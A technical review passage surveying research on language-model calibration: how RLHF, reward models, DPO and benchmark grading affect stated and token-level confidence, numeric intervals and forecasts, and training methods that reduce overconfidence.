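A model that stops hedging will seem almost as sure to readers as one that claims certainty. In another experiment, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities with only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on nearly 90% of the replies that expressed certainty and about the same share of those that expressed neither certainty nor doubt. When a reply expressed doubt, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

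*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive people found an answer and how highly they rated its quality. This alone doesn't show that assertiveness influenced the ratings, because good answers may also be more assertive. However, Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests giving raters pairs of equally assertive answers, so that differences in assertiveness can't affect which one they prefer.

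Some developers use a language model in place of human raters, and its bias against expressed doubt can be much stronger than theirs. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a Llama 3 model compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo and favoured GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the experimenters added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%. This is a cleaner test than the human data because only the wording changed.

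### Reward models and attached confidence scores

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested reward models in a similar way. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They extended each prompt to request a confidence score from 0 to 10 and attached a random score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

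The percentages below come from the counts in the paper. The two middle columns compare an answer with a copy that differs only in its score.

| Model | Prefers the better answer, no scores | Prefers high score, same better answer | Prefers high score, same worse answer | Prefers worse answer with high score to better answer with low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
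| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

Without confidence scores, ArmoRM rated the worse answer higher in 8% of pairs. This rose to 59% when the worse answer had a high confidence score and the better one a low score. When the same wrong answer was shown with a high and a low confidence score, ArmoRM rated the high-confidence version higher in 2,598 of 2,972 cases, whereas a reward model that encouraged calibration would favor the low-confidence version.

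Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model tuned by DPO, showed a much weaker bias than the other two models, which are separate reward models of the kind used in RLHF. Its reward for an answer depends on how much more probable tuning has made that answer. Three models are too few to conclude that DPO generally produces less bias.

The worse answers in RewardBench are not always false, since some may be worse in tone or length. Leng and colleagues also note that the data used to train reward models seldom contain confidence scores. The models therefore probably did not learn this preference from raters' judgements of such scores, and may instead be applying a general preference for assertive text. The counts also don't show the size of the difference in reward, which determines how strongly the language model will respond for a given β.

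### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

Leng and colleagues also compared two published models before and after preference tuning, a Llama-3-8B model tuned with PPO and Tulu 2 7B tuned with DPO. The models answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their ratings covered a fairly broad range before tuning and were mostly high afterwards.

The researchers' own training runs show a smaller change. They trained a Llama and a Mistral model with PPO and compared each with its SFT version on six datasets, with and without written reasoning, for a total of 24 comparisons. The ECE rose in only 11 of them, by at most 0.03, and fell in the other 13, although the researchers describe PPO as making calibration worse.

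Changes in accuracy explain much of this. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Estimated this way, average stated confidence rose in all 24 comparisons, but only by about one percentage point on average. Accuracy often rose by more, which lowered the ECE. Confidence had little room to rise, because the estimates for the SFT models were already between 86% and nearly 100%.

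None of the training prompts in these runs asked for a confidence score, so the reward model could have little direct effect on the scores. A second set of runs used the same reward models but added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The next table shows the results for Llama when it answered without written reasoning. The confidence figures are estimated by the method above and are upper limits if the model was not overconfident at every level.

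| Test | Average confidence: SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence requests | AUROC: SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 98.3% | 99.4% | 100% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 96.6% | 97.9% | 100% | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| CommonsenseQA | 92.6% | 93.7% | 99.7% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 87.3% | 89.0% | 98.8% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
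| Counting objects | 98.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Professional knowledge | 91.1% | 91.2% | 99.6% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

When the reward model scored answers that included a confidence figure, the language model learned to write the highest figure almost every time. Its stated confidence came to resemble that of the imaginary model C, which recalibration could not repair. This is the strongest evidence that a biased reward model causes overconfidence, because both kinds of run used the same starting model and reward model.

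The effect was weaker for Mistral, whose reward model was trained on different data. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral's estimated confidence rose from 93.7% after SFT to 95.2% after ordinary PPO and 96.0% after PPO with the requests. On some exact tasks, calibration was already poor before PPO. Llama's SFT version got only 12% of the school mathematics problems right without written reasoning, yet its stated confidence was about 98%. Leng and colleagues then developed training methods that correct the reward for stated confidence.

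### Tests that reward a guess

Developers also judge their models by benchmark scores, which can encourage guessing even without biased raters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better policy.

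"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions may still give "I don't know" a lower score than a passable answer that contains invented details.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that is calibrated in a broad sense must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in its training data appear only once, the model should get roughly 20% or more of such facts wrong. Post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but it would lose the benchmark points it gets from lucky guesses.

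Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if p, the chance that the answer is right, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points, and the expected score is 10p − 9. On average, an answer with a 95% chance of being right scores 0.5 points, one with a 90% chance scores zero, and one with an 80% chance loses a point. At t = 0.99, the penalty is 99 points.

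Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 99% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 30% chance on the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets 71.4 right on average, compared with 59.4 if it abstains on the hard ones. Under ordinary grading, answering everything therefore scores 12 points higher. If each wrong answer loses 9 points, answering everything scores 71.4 − 9 × 28.6 = −186, while abstaining on the hard questions scores 59.4 − 9 × 0.6 = 54.

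Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold because otherwise no single policy is best for every penalty. A model that abstains whenever its confidence is below 90% would do badly on a test with a small penalty for wrong answers. If the question states the threshold, the same model can adjust to each test, as long as it estimates its chance of being right accurately. An overconfident model that gives 95% confidence to answers with an 80% chance of being right would answer at t = 0.9 and lose an average of one point per answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, proposes "open-rubric" tests of this kind.

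A test with one threshold only shows whether the model's confidence is on the correct side of it. Testing at many thresholds would reveal more, much as a proper scoring rule does by averaging over all of them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose the simpler change of adding a calibration column to leaderboards and keeping the current grading.

The argument about benchmarks shows what the grading rewards, but not how much developers have changed their training in response. It also applies to post-training as a whole, and Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Because a reward for correctness alone does not depend on stated confidence, the incentive is a better explanation for why models rarely abstain than for why they write "99%".

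### When stated confidence is the better reading

Stated confidence can still be more accurate than the alternatives in a tuned model. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA. It describes its results as a comparison between stated confidence and the models' own probabilities. But token probabilities were unavailable for many of these models, so the study instead measured how often ten sampled answers to each question agreed.

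To obtain stated confidence, they asked the model for an answer and the probability that it was right. In another version, the model gave four guesses, each with a probability, and the researchers kept the one it rated most likely. The ECEs for the science questions were as follows:

| Model | Agreement confidence | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
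| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Across the three question sets, stated confidence with one guess had a lower ECE than agreement confidence in 12 of 15 cases, but at least halved the ECE in only three. With four guesses, its ECE was lower in 14 cases and at least halved in eight. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the model consider other answers. Tian and colleagues took this idea from the finding in psychology that considering the opposite view reduces people's overconfidence.

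Better calibration did not always bring better discrimination between right and wrong answers. The researchers discarded the answers with the lowest confidence and measured the accuracy of the rest, averaged over all cut-offs. On the trivia questions, Claude 1 scored 0.839 with stated confidence (one guess) and 0.915 with agreement confidence. Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 0.793 and 0.865. Sampling each question ten times and measuring agreement would therefore have been a better way to find errors in these models' trivia answers than asking the models for their confidence.

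The main experiments compare different measures of confidence on the same finished models, so they cannot show whether RLHF made stated confidence better or worse. Stated confidence may have looked good mainly because it was compared with agreement confidence, which was so inflated.

### Asking about every option

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who also tested the effect of the chat template on token confidence, did compare base and tuned models. They used three methods on MMLU questions: the probability of "true" when the model was asked whether an answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Average ECEs for the six pairs of models were:

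| Method | Base model | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 |
| Stated in words | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

With the chat template, every tuned model was worse calibrated than its base model under all three methods. An ECE of 0.608 for stated percentages seems incompatible with the results of Tian and colleagues, whose models had ECEs below 0.08 on trivia questions.

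Most of this contrast could come from which answers the model was asked to rate. Tian and colleagues asked only about the model's own best answer, whereas the later study asked about all four options in turn, three of which were wrong. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly and always writes "90%" as its confidence. The first method gives an ECE of 0.05. With the second, only 25% of the rated answers are right, so the ECE is 0.65.

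Rating every option tests whether the model can recognize a wrong answer, which the other method does not test. Only one of the four options is right, so the confidences should add up to 100%. With the chat template, they added up to between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method. Such a model may therefore confidently approve a wrong figure when a person asks it to check one.

A model can be poor at rating answers it would never choose and still report sensible confidence in its own, so the high ECEs for stated percentages are a poor guide to how often a model's own "95%" will be wrong. The study also corrected for percentages that the model tends to favour regardless of the question, by comparing the probability of each possible percentage with its probability when the question was missing. Someone using a chat assistant would see the uncorrected figure.

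Base models also had an average ECE of 0.393 when stating percentages, so tuning is not the only source of the problem. Base models learn little from ordinary text about rating an answer from 0 to 100.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. One version of the prompt put the answer in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and the other put it in the user's message. The answers were identical, so a model that judged only their content would have been equally confident in both versions.

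On average, models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The difference was 15.8 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for confidence expressed in words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect.

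The bias in stated percentages was 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B. One prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the word "your".

A simple possible remedy for this bias is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. In the MMLU test, this reduced the average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 for the probability of "true", from 0.608 to 0.429 for stated percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for confidence expressed in words. Only the last result is better than the base models' average.

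Any general fall in confidence would produce part of this improvement, because three quarters of the options were wrong. The study does not report an AUROC, so it does not show how much the remedy helps a user find errors.

Tests without answer options are more informative about exact work. On GSM8K, which requires a numerical answer, models' stated confidence was on average 10.1 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as their own, and the ECE was 0.080 higher. For Qwen3 30B, however, the differences were only 0.7 points and 0.003. The bias also appeared in GPT-5.2, a commercial model, whose stated confidence on MMLU was 11.2 points higher for answers presented as its own.

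## Numeric answers and the intervals around them

Preference tuning could make a model's figures less accurate or make the model overconfident in them. One problem can occur without the other. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training made models more accurate on average but worse calibrated. Both problems can also occur in a single answer. When Huang and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct for the founding year of the University of San Diego, it answered 1851 instead of 1949, with an average token probability of 0.976.

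### Accuracy on mathematics problems

Huang and colleagues also checked whether DPO changes a model's mathematical accuracy. They tuned Mistral-7B for ten passes over the same preference data and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and school science (ARC-Challenge). The last row of the table gives results for their own variant of DPO, which limits how far training can separate the preferred answer from the rejected one.

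| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 49.51% | 62.69% | 63.65% |
| After standard DPO | 49.51% | 61.76% | 63.65% |
| After bounded DPO | 51.55% | 62.70% | 63.65% |

Standard DPO left the mathematics score unchanged. The MMLU score fell by about 130 questions out of 14,000, a drop that is small but too large to be chance. Accuracy on the 22,267 factual recall questions fell more, from 47.6% after the first pass to 42.9% after the tenth.

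The bounded variant's lead on GSM8K comes from 27 of 1,319 problems and could be chance. All three models also have exactly the same score on ARC-Challenge, which is odd because ten passes of training would normally change at least a few answers. These figures are weak evidence, but they give no sign that DPO damages arithmetic.

The preference pairs in this experiment were general chat answers. The result could be quite different if the preferred answer in every pair were correct and the rejected one wrong. Each preference would then carry the same information as an answer check, and DPO would push the model towards correct solutions. Rewards from answer checks produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain on a mathematics competition. The content of the pairs probably matters more for accuracy than the use of preferences.

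### Agreement between worked solutions

A model's confidence in its mathematical answers depends heavily on whether it writes out its reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base models they tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, but underconfident on both GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition-level problems) when they reasoned in writing. Finished models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct.

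The underconfidence follows from the way the study measured confidence. Suppose a model solves a problem 50 times. Thirty solutions end in the right answer, 7, and the other 20 contain errors and end in a dozen different numbers. The agreement confidence for 7 is 60%. But if most problems look like this, the most common answer will be right nearly every time. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K, where the right answer was almost always the most common one, but often with a modest share of the solutions.

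The 60% figure is exact for someone who asks the model once, because 30 of the 50 solutions are right. It is too low only for someone who takes the most common of the 50 answers. In high-precision work, this kind of error means people lose time checking right answers, but it lets few wrong answers through.

On harder problems, the wrong solutions may resemble one another more. If a model uses the same unsuitable method in most attempts, its wrong answers will agree, and agreement confidence will be too high. This could explain why finished models were overconfident on the competition problems, although Nakkiran and colleagues did not test it. Tuning that concentrates a model on its most common answer would then bring confidence closer to accuracy on the set where that answer is usually right, and take it further away on the set where it is often wrong.

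The study tested its conjecture that base models lose calibration when they cannot predict their own final answers. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, the researchers trained a small LoRA add-on to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's final answers would be distributed. When the models answered immediately, the add-ons generally predicted well and calibration was good. Both the predictions and calibration were poor when the models wrote out their reasoning first.

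None of the models in this test had gone through preference tuning, so written reasoning can upset calibration by itself, though all the models came from one family. An experimenter who compared a base model's immediate answers with a tuned model's reasoned ones would wrongly attribute part of this effect to tuning.

### Intervals for rough estimates

FermiEval, a benchmark by Epstein and colleagues, uses questions from Science Olympiad competitions to test the intervals that models give for rough estimates. The accepted answers are powers of ten, such as 10¹³ for the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania and 10¹¹ for the pounds of ants on Earth. The model has to give a lower and an upper power of ten at a requested level of confidence.

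The researchers tested small, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 500 questions. On average, intervals that should have contained the true value 99% of the time contained it 65% of the time. A user who relied on the 99% figure would expect 5 misses in 500 questions but get about 175.

For GPT-4o-mini, the study also built intervals from token probabilities. It asked the model for a single whole number, read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens, and collected the most probable numbers until their combined probability passed the requested level. The interval ran from the smallest number collected to the largest. The table compares these intervals with the ones the model wrote. A lower interval score is better.

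| Requested level | Coverage, written interval | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, written | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 27.92 | 33.32 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.89 | 55.58 | 52.70 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 237.57 | 191.03 |

The coverage of the written intervals hardly depended on the requested level. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.64, a difference that chance alone could produce with 500 questions, so asking for 99% intervals had about the same effect as asking for 90% intervals.

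The misses were also large. At the 99% level, the score adds 200 points for each power of ten by which an interval misses the true value. The average score was 237.57 and 36% of the intervals missed, so the average miss was about three powers of ten, or a factor of a thousand. A few enormous misses may account for much of this average.

The token probabilities of this finished chat model evidently contained information about its uncertainty that its written intervals left out. Intervals derived from those probabilities were still overconfident at the highest level, 99%, where 10% of the values fell outside them. At the 90% level, they had much better coverage than the written intervals but a worse interval score.

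#### The truncated-distribution hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues propose the "perception tunnel" as an explanation for the flat coverage. They assume that the model has a reasonable distribution over possible answers but works from only a slice of it each time it answers. The slice contains a fixed share β of the total probability, and its position varies randomly between attempts. The model then gives the interval that would be correct if the slice were the whole distribution.

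An interval that covers a share 1 − α of the slice covers only

(1 − α) × β

of the whole distribution. With β = 0.65, the expected coverage is 0.59 for a request of 90%, 0.62 for 95% and 0.64 for 99%. GPT-4o-mini's results of 0.63, 0.59 and 0.64 are close to this. Even a request for 100% would give only 0.65.

If the hypothesis is right, a user can also recover the correct 90% interval by asking for it many times. With β = 0.65, the lower limits will fall at random between the 3rd and the 38th percentile of the whole distribution. The 5th percentile of these lower limits is then the 5th percentile of the whole distribution, which is the correct lower limit. The same method works for the upper limits, and Epstein and colleagues prove that it works for any β. For a 99% interval, however, the user needs the 0.5th percentile of the lower limits, which takes several hundred repetitions of every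 question.

The paper reports no experiment with this remedy. A simpler possible explanation for the flat coverage is that the model writes intervals of a habitual width, whatever level the user requests. Repeating a question would help to separate the two explanations, because the limits should vary considerably if the model works from a different slice each time and stay much the same if it follows a habit.

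A related argument in the paper is that once a model has written one line of reasoning, its answer depends on the assumptions in that reasoning, and the spread of likely answers narrows on average. If the model misestimates the area of Pennsylvania in its first step, it can be certain about the rest of the calculation and still get the wrong answer. Averaging over several separate lines of reasoning restores the lost spread. Some narrowing is appropriate, though, because good reasoning supplies information that should make the model more confident.

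#### Widening the intervals by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects the intervals without explaining why they are too narrow. The user takes a set of questions with known answers and records how far each true value lies outside the model's interval, in orders of magnitude. If the interval runs from 10² to 10⁴ and the true value is 10⁵, the result is 1. If the true value lies inside the interval, the result is minus the distance to the nearer limit.

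The user then sorts the n results from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 500 questions and a target of 99%, this is position 496, the fifth largest result. If that result is 3, the user extends every new interval by three powers of ten at each end.

The method works because the result for a new question is equally likely to fall at any position among the old results, so the chance that it is no larger than the one at position 496 is at least 496/501, or just over 99%. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model produced its intervals. In FermiEval, the corrected intervals had almost exactly the requested coverage. At the 99% level, the interval score fell by an average of 59% across the three models in the detailed results (the abstract gives 54%).

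The guarantee has one condition, which is that the old and new questions are exchangeable. Like cards from one shuffled deck, they must not differ in order or origin in a way that makes the new ones harder. A correction fitted on physics questions carries no guarantee for tax questions. It also loses its guarantee if the developer updates the model, or if users send the model only the cases they found difficult.

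Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all questions. The method widens every interval by the same amount, so coverage may be nearly 100% on easy questions and far below the target on hard ones. A company could meet its 99% target overall and still have coverage well below 99% on the cases it worries about.

Very high coverage levels also require many known answers, at least 99 for a 99% interval and at least 999 for a 99.9% interval. With fewer, the required position is past the end of the list, and only an infinitely wide interval has guaranteed coverage.

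The correction also doesn't add to the model's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini's score at the 99% level was still 108.98 after the correction. A score that high means that the intervals are extremely wide, the few remaining misses are enormous, or both. The corrected intervals would reflect the model's uncertainty more accurately, but they would be of little use to an engineer choosing a beam.

### Forecasts with newer models

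*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 newer models on 1,000 numeric questions generated from news articles. One asks for the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025, and another for the number of confirmed deaths in an air crash. The answers come from articles published between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 older news articles before giving a 90% interval.

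No model reached 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. The best model missed about twice as often as a 90% level allows, and the worst nearly four times as often. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same developer.

Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for intervals at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels. Unlike GPT-4o-mini in FermiEval, all three models widened their intervals as the requested level rose. They did not widen them enough, and the shortfall grew at higher levels. The models also tended to give wider intervals on questions where their estimates were worse, so the widths carried some information about difficulty.

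When the prompt did not mention a confidence level, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, so about a third of the benchmark's true values fell outside the models' ranges. This matters in ordinary use because chat models often give a range without being asked for one. For example, GPT-5.1 answered a question about Montreal's population in 2027 with an estimate of 4.76 million and a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, with no confidence level.

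Coverage also depended on the size of the number. For true values between 1 and 10, coverage was above 80% for most models. For values above 100,000, it was below 65% for most and below 50% for several. A single coverage figure for a model can therefore overstate its coverage for large values such as national budgets and understate it for small counts.

More reasoning usually increased coverage. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low reasoning effort to 69.7% at medium and 72.6% at high, but GPT-5.1 showed no consistent gain, with 77.1%, 78.4% and 76.0%. The Opus results are hard to reconcile with the idea that written reasoning mainly narrows a model's view. Longer reasoning may also lead a model to consider more ways its first estimate could be wrong.

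Repeated searching was a useful warning sign of low coverage, which was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to difficulty, since models keep searching when they cannot find a clear answer.

### Comparisons that include the base model

FermiEval and QuantSightBench tested finished models but not their base versions, so they show that these models give overconfident intervals, but not that preference tuning, or even post-training, made them overconfident. The base models might have done just as badly. One of the open models in FermiEval, OpenHermes-2.5, had gone through SFT but no preference tuning, and its intervals were also too narrow. However, it was trained largely on answers written by GPT-4, a preference-tuned model, and may have learned its overconfidence from them.

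Time-series forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because a base model can do it without following instructions. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, wrote past values as a string of digits and let the model continue it. They sampled twenty continuations and used their spread to measure the model's uncertainty.

The forecasts were scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. For any threshold, a forecast implies a probability that the value will be below it, and this probability has a Brier score. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds. If a forecast is a single number with no spread, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the true value.

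On eight real time series, the chat versions of LLaMA-2 typically scored markedly worse than the base versions of the same size. GPT-4 also did worse than GPT-3, and Gruver and colleagues suggest RLHF as a likely reason. The GPT comparison is weak evidence for this because the two are different models and split numbers into tokens differently. With GPT-3, the researchers could put spaces between the digits so that each digit became one token, but this didn't work well with GPT-4. The LLaMA-2 comparison avoids this problem because the chat and base versions split numbers in the same way.

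*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) compared more pairs on 71 forecasting tasks that combine numbers with text. In one task, the text includes the days a cash machine will be out of service, so the right forecast for those days is zero. The score is a version of the CRPS that gives extra weight to the periods the text is about and penalizes impossible values.

The models produced forecasts by two methods. In the first, the model extends the series one value at a time, much as in the work of Gruver and colleagues. In the second, used only with finished models, the model is told to write the whole forecast in a fixed format. Lower scores are better.

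| Model | Base, one value at a time | Finished, one value at a time | Finished, whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.236 | 0.539 | 0.286 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.262 | 0.264 | 0.523 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.910 | 1.974 | 0.290 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.995 | 1.937 | 0.463 |

With the first method, post-training more than doubled the error of Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The post-trained Llama did worse than ARIMA (0.475), a standard statistical method that ignores the text. But Mixtral's error did not change, although its developer used both SFT and DPO, so preference tuning doesn't always make a model's forecasts worse.

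The third column shows that the results depend heavily on the format. When the post-trained Llama wrote the whole forecast at once, most of its loss disappeared. The post-trained Qwen2.5-7B did far better this way than its base version had with the first method, while Mixtral did much worse. Part of the apparent damage from post-training therefore comes from a mismatch between the model and the way the experimenters questioned it, similar to the effect of the chat template in multiple-choice tests.

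Average scores can also exaggerate the damage, because a few very bad forecasts weigh heavily in them. Williams and colleagues also ranked the methods on each task. The base version of Llama-3-70B had an average rank of 6.5 and the finished version 8.2, a much smaller difference than you would expect from the doubled error. The finished model was somewhat worse on a typical task and probably failed badly on a few.

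Each of these forecasting scores combines the accuracy of the central estimate with the width of the spread around it. A tuned model could therefore score worse because its forecasts are too narrow, centred on the wrong value, or both. The results show that tuning often made numeric forecasts worse in the format that suits base models, but they don't establish that it made the models overconfident about numbers.

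*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) avoids this difficulty by using texts whose numbers determine the correct probability. If a story describes a bag with seven red marbles and three blue ones, a calibrated model should continue "She drew a marble, and it was" with "red" 70% of the time. Instruction tuning helped by moving more of the models' total probability onto the relevant words, but it also concentrated too much of that probability on one of them. Which word the models favored often depended more on the words themselves or their order than on the numbers in the text. The paper links this excessive concentration to both SFT and reward-based tuning.

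## Experiments with rewards and losses that discourage overconfidence

If a training objective causes overconfidence, changing only the objective should change the model's confidence. This is a stronger test than comparing published checkpoints, which can also differ in data, prompts and training length. Researchers have run such experiments on preference tuning, rewards for stated confidence and the training of token probabilities.

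### Correcting the reward for stated confidence

Leng and colleagues, who had found that reward models prefer high confidence scores even on wrong answers, tried two ways of removing this preference. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model some extra training. They took pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer and copied each answer twice, once with a random high score and once with a random low one. Writing r for the reward, the extra training minimizes

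−ln σ(r(preferred, high) − r(preferred, low)) − ln σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term of the loss trains the reward model to favour high confidence in the better answer, and the second trains it to favour low confidence in the worse one. The method needs no answer key, but it treats rejected answers as wrong, even though some are rejected only because of their tone or length.

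The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score from the answer, gets the reward r for the rest, and compares r with a running average of earlier rewards. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, PPO-C adds 0.5 × |r| × (s − 0.5) to r when r is at or above the average and subtracts it when r is below. If the average is 1, an answer with a reward of 2 receives 2.5 at full confidence and 1.5 at zero confidence, while an answer with a reward of 0.8 receives 0.6 at full confidence and 1.0 at zero.

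This adjustment is linear in s, so it has the same fault as the linear score. The best report is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the average slope is negative or positive. PPO-C removes the general preference for high confidence, but it does not reward a model for reporting intermediate confidence, such as 70%, when that is accurate.

The table compares both methods with PPO using the original reward model, for Llama-3-8B without written reasoning. All three runs used the training prompts that included requests for a confidence score.

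| Test | ECE: original reward | PPO-M | PPO-C | AUROC: original reward | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.864 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.129 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.443 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Counting objects | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.484 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
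| Professional knowledge | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.395 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On the same six tests with written reasoning, PPO-M produced a lower ECE than training with the original reward in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Since the runs differed only in the reward model, this is good evidence that the original reward model's bias had been raising the stated confidence.

On exact tasks, the improvement is smaller than it looks. With written reasoning, PPO-M cut the ECE on GSM8K by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points, to 77.0%. Adding accuracy and ECE, as before, gives an estimated average confidence of 99.8% with the original reward and 96.1% with PPO-M. About two fifths of the drop in ECE therefore came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. Without written reasoning, the PPO-M model got 12% of these problems right, but its confidence was still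 about 96%.

Ordinary PPO, whose prompts never ask for confidence, is a harder baseline to beat. PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 11 of 12 cases but a higher AUROC in only five. It mostly lowered the model's confidence, and often did not make that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Neither method made the model worse at conversation, as scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, stayed at about 8.0 out of 10.

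Leng and colleagues also added the two PPO-M terms to the DPO loss. They used the new loss to train a Mistral-7B model that had already gone through DPO, and trained a second copy with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. On GSM8K with written reasoning, the ECE was 0.418 at the start, 0.346 after more ordinary DPO and 0.189 with the new terms. The AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.60 with ordinary DPO and to 0.72 with the new terms, so here the model's confidence did become more informative. On SciQ without reasoning, however, ordinary DPO did better, with an ECE of 0.015 compared with 0.097 for the new loss.

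### A ceiling on the DPO margin

Huang and colleagues changed the DPO loss to limit token confidence. To stop the margin m between the preferred and the rejected answer from growing without limit, they replaced βm with the smaller of βm and a ceiling M:

loss = −ln σ(min(βm, M)), where M = 3.8 × e^(−H/ln V)

H is the entropy of the reference model and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once βm reaches the ceiling, the loss stops changing and the pair no longer affects the model. The ceiling is 3.8 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token and falls to 1.4 when it spreads its probability evenly over all tokens. This is meant to allow less sharpening where the reference model is less certain.

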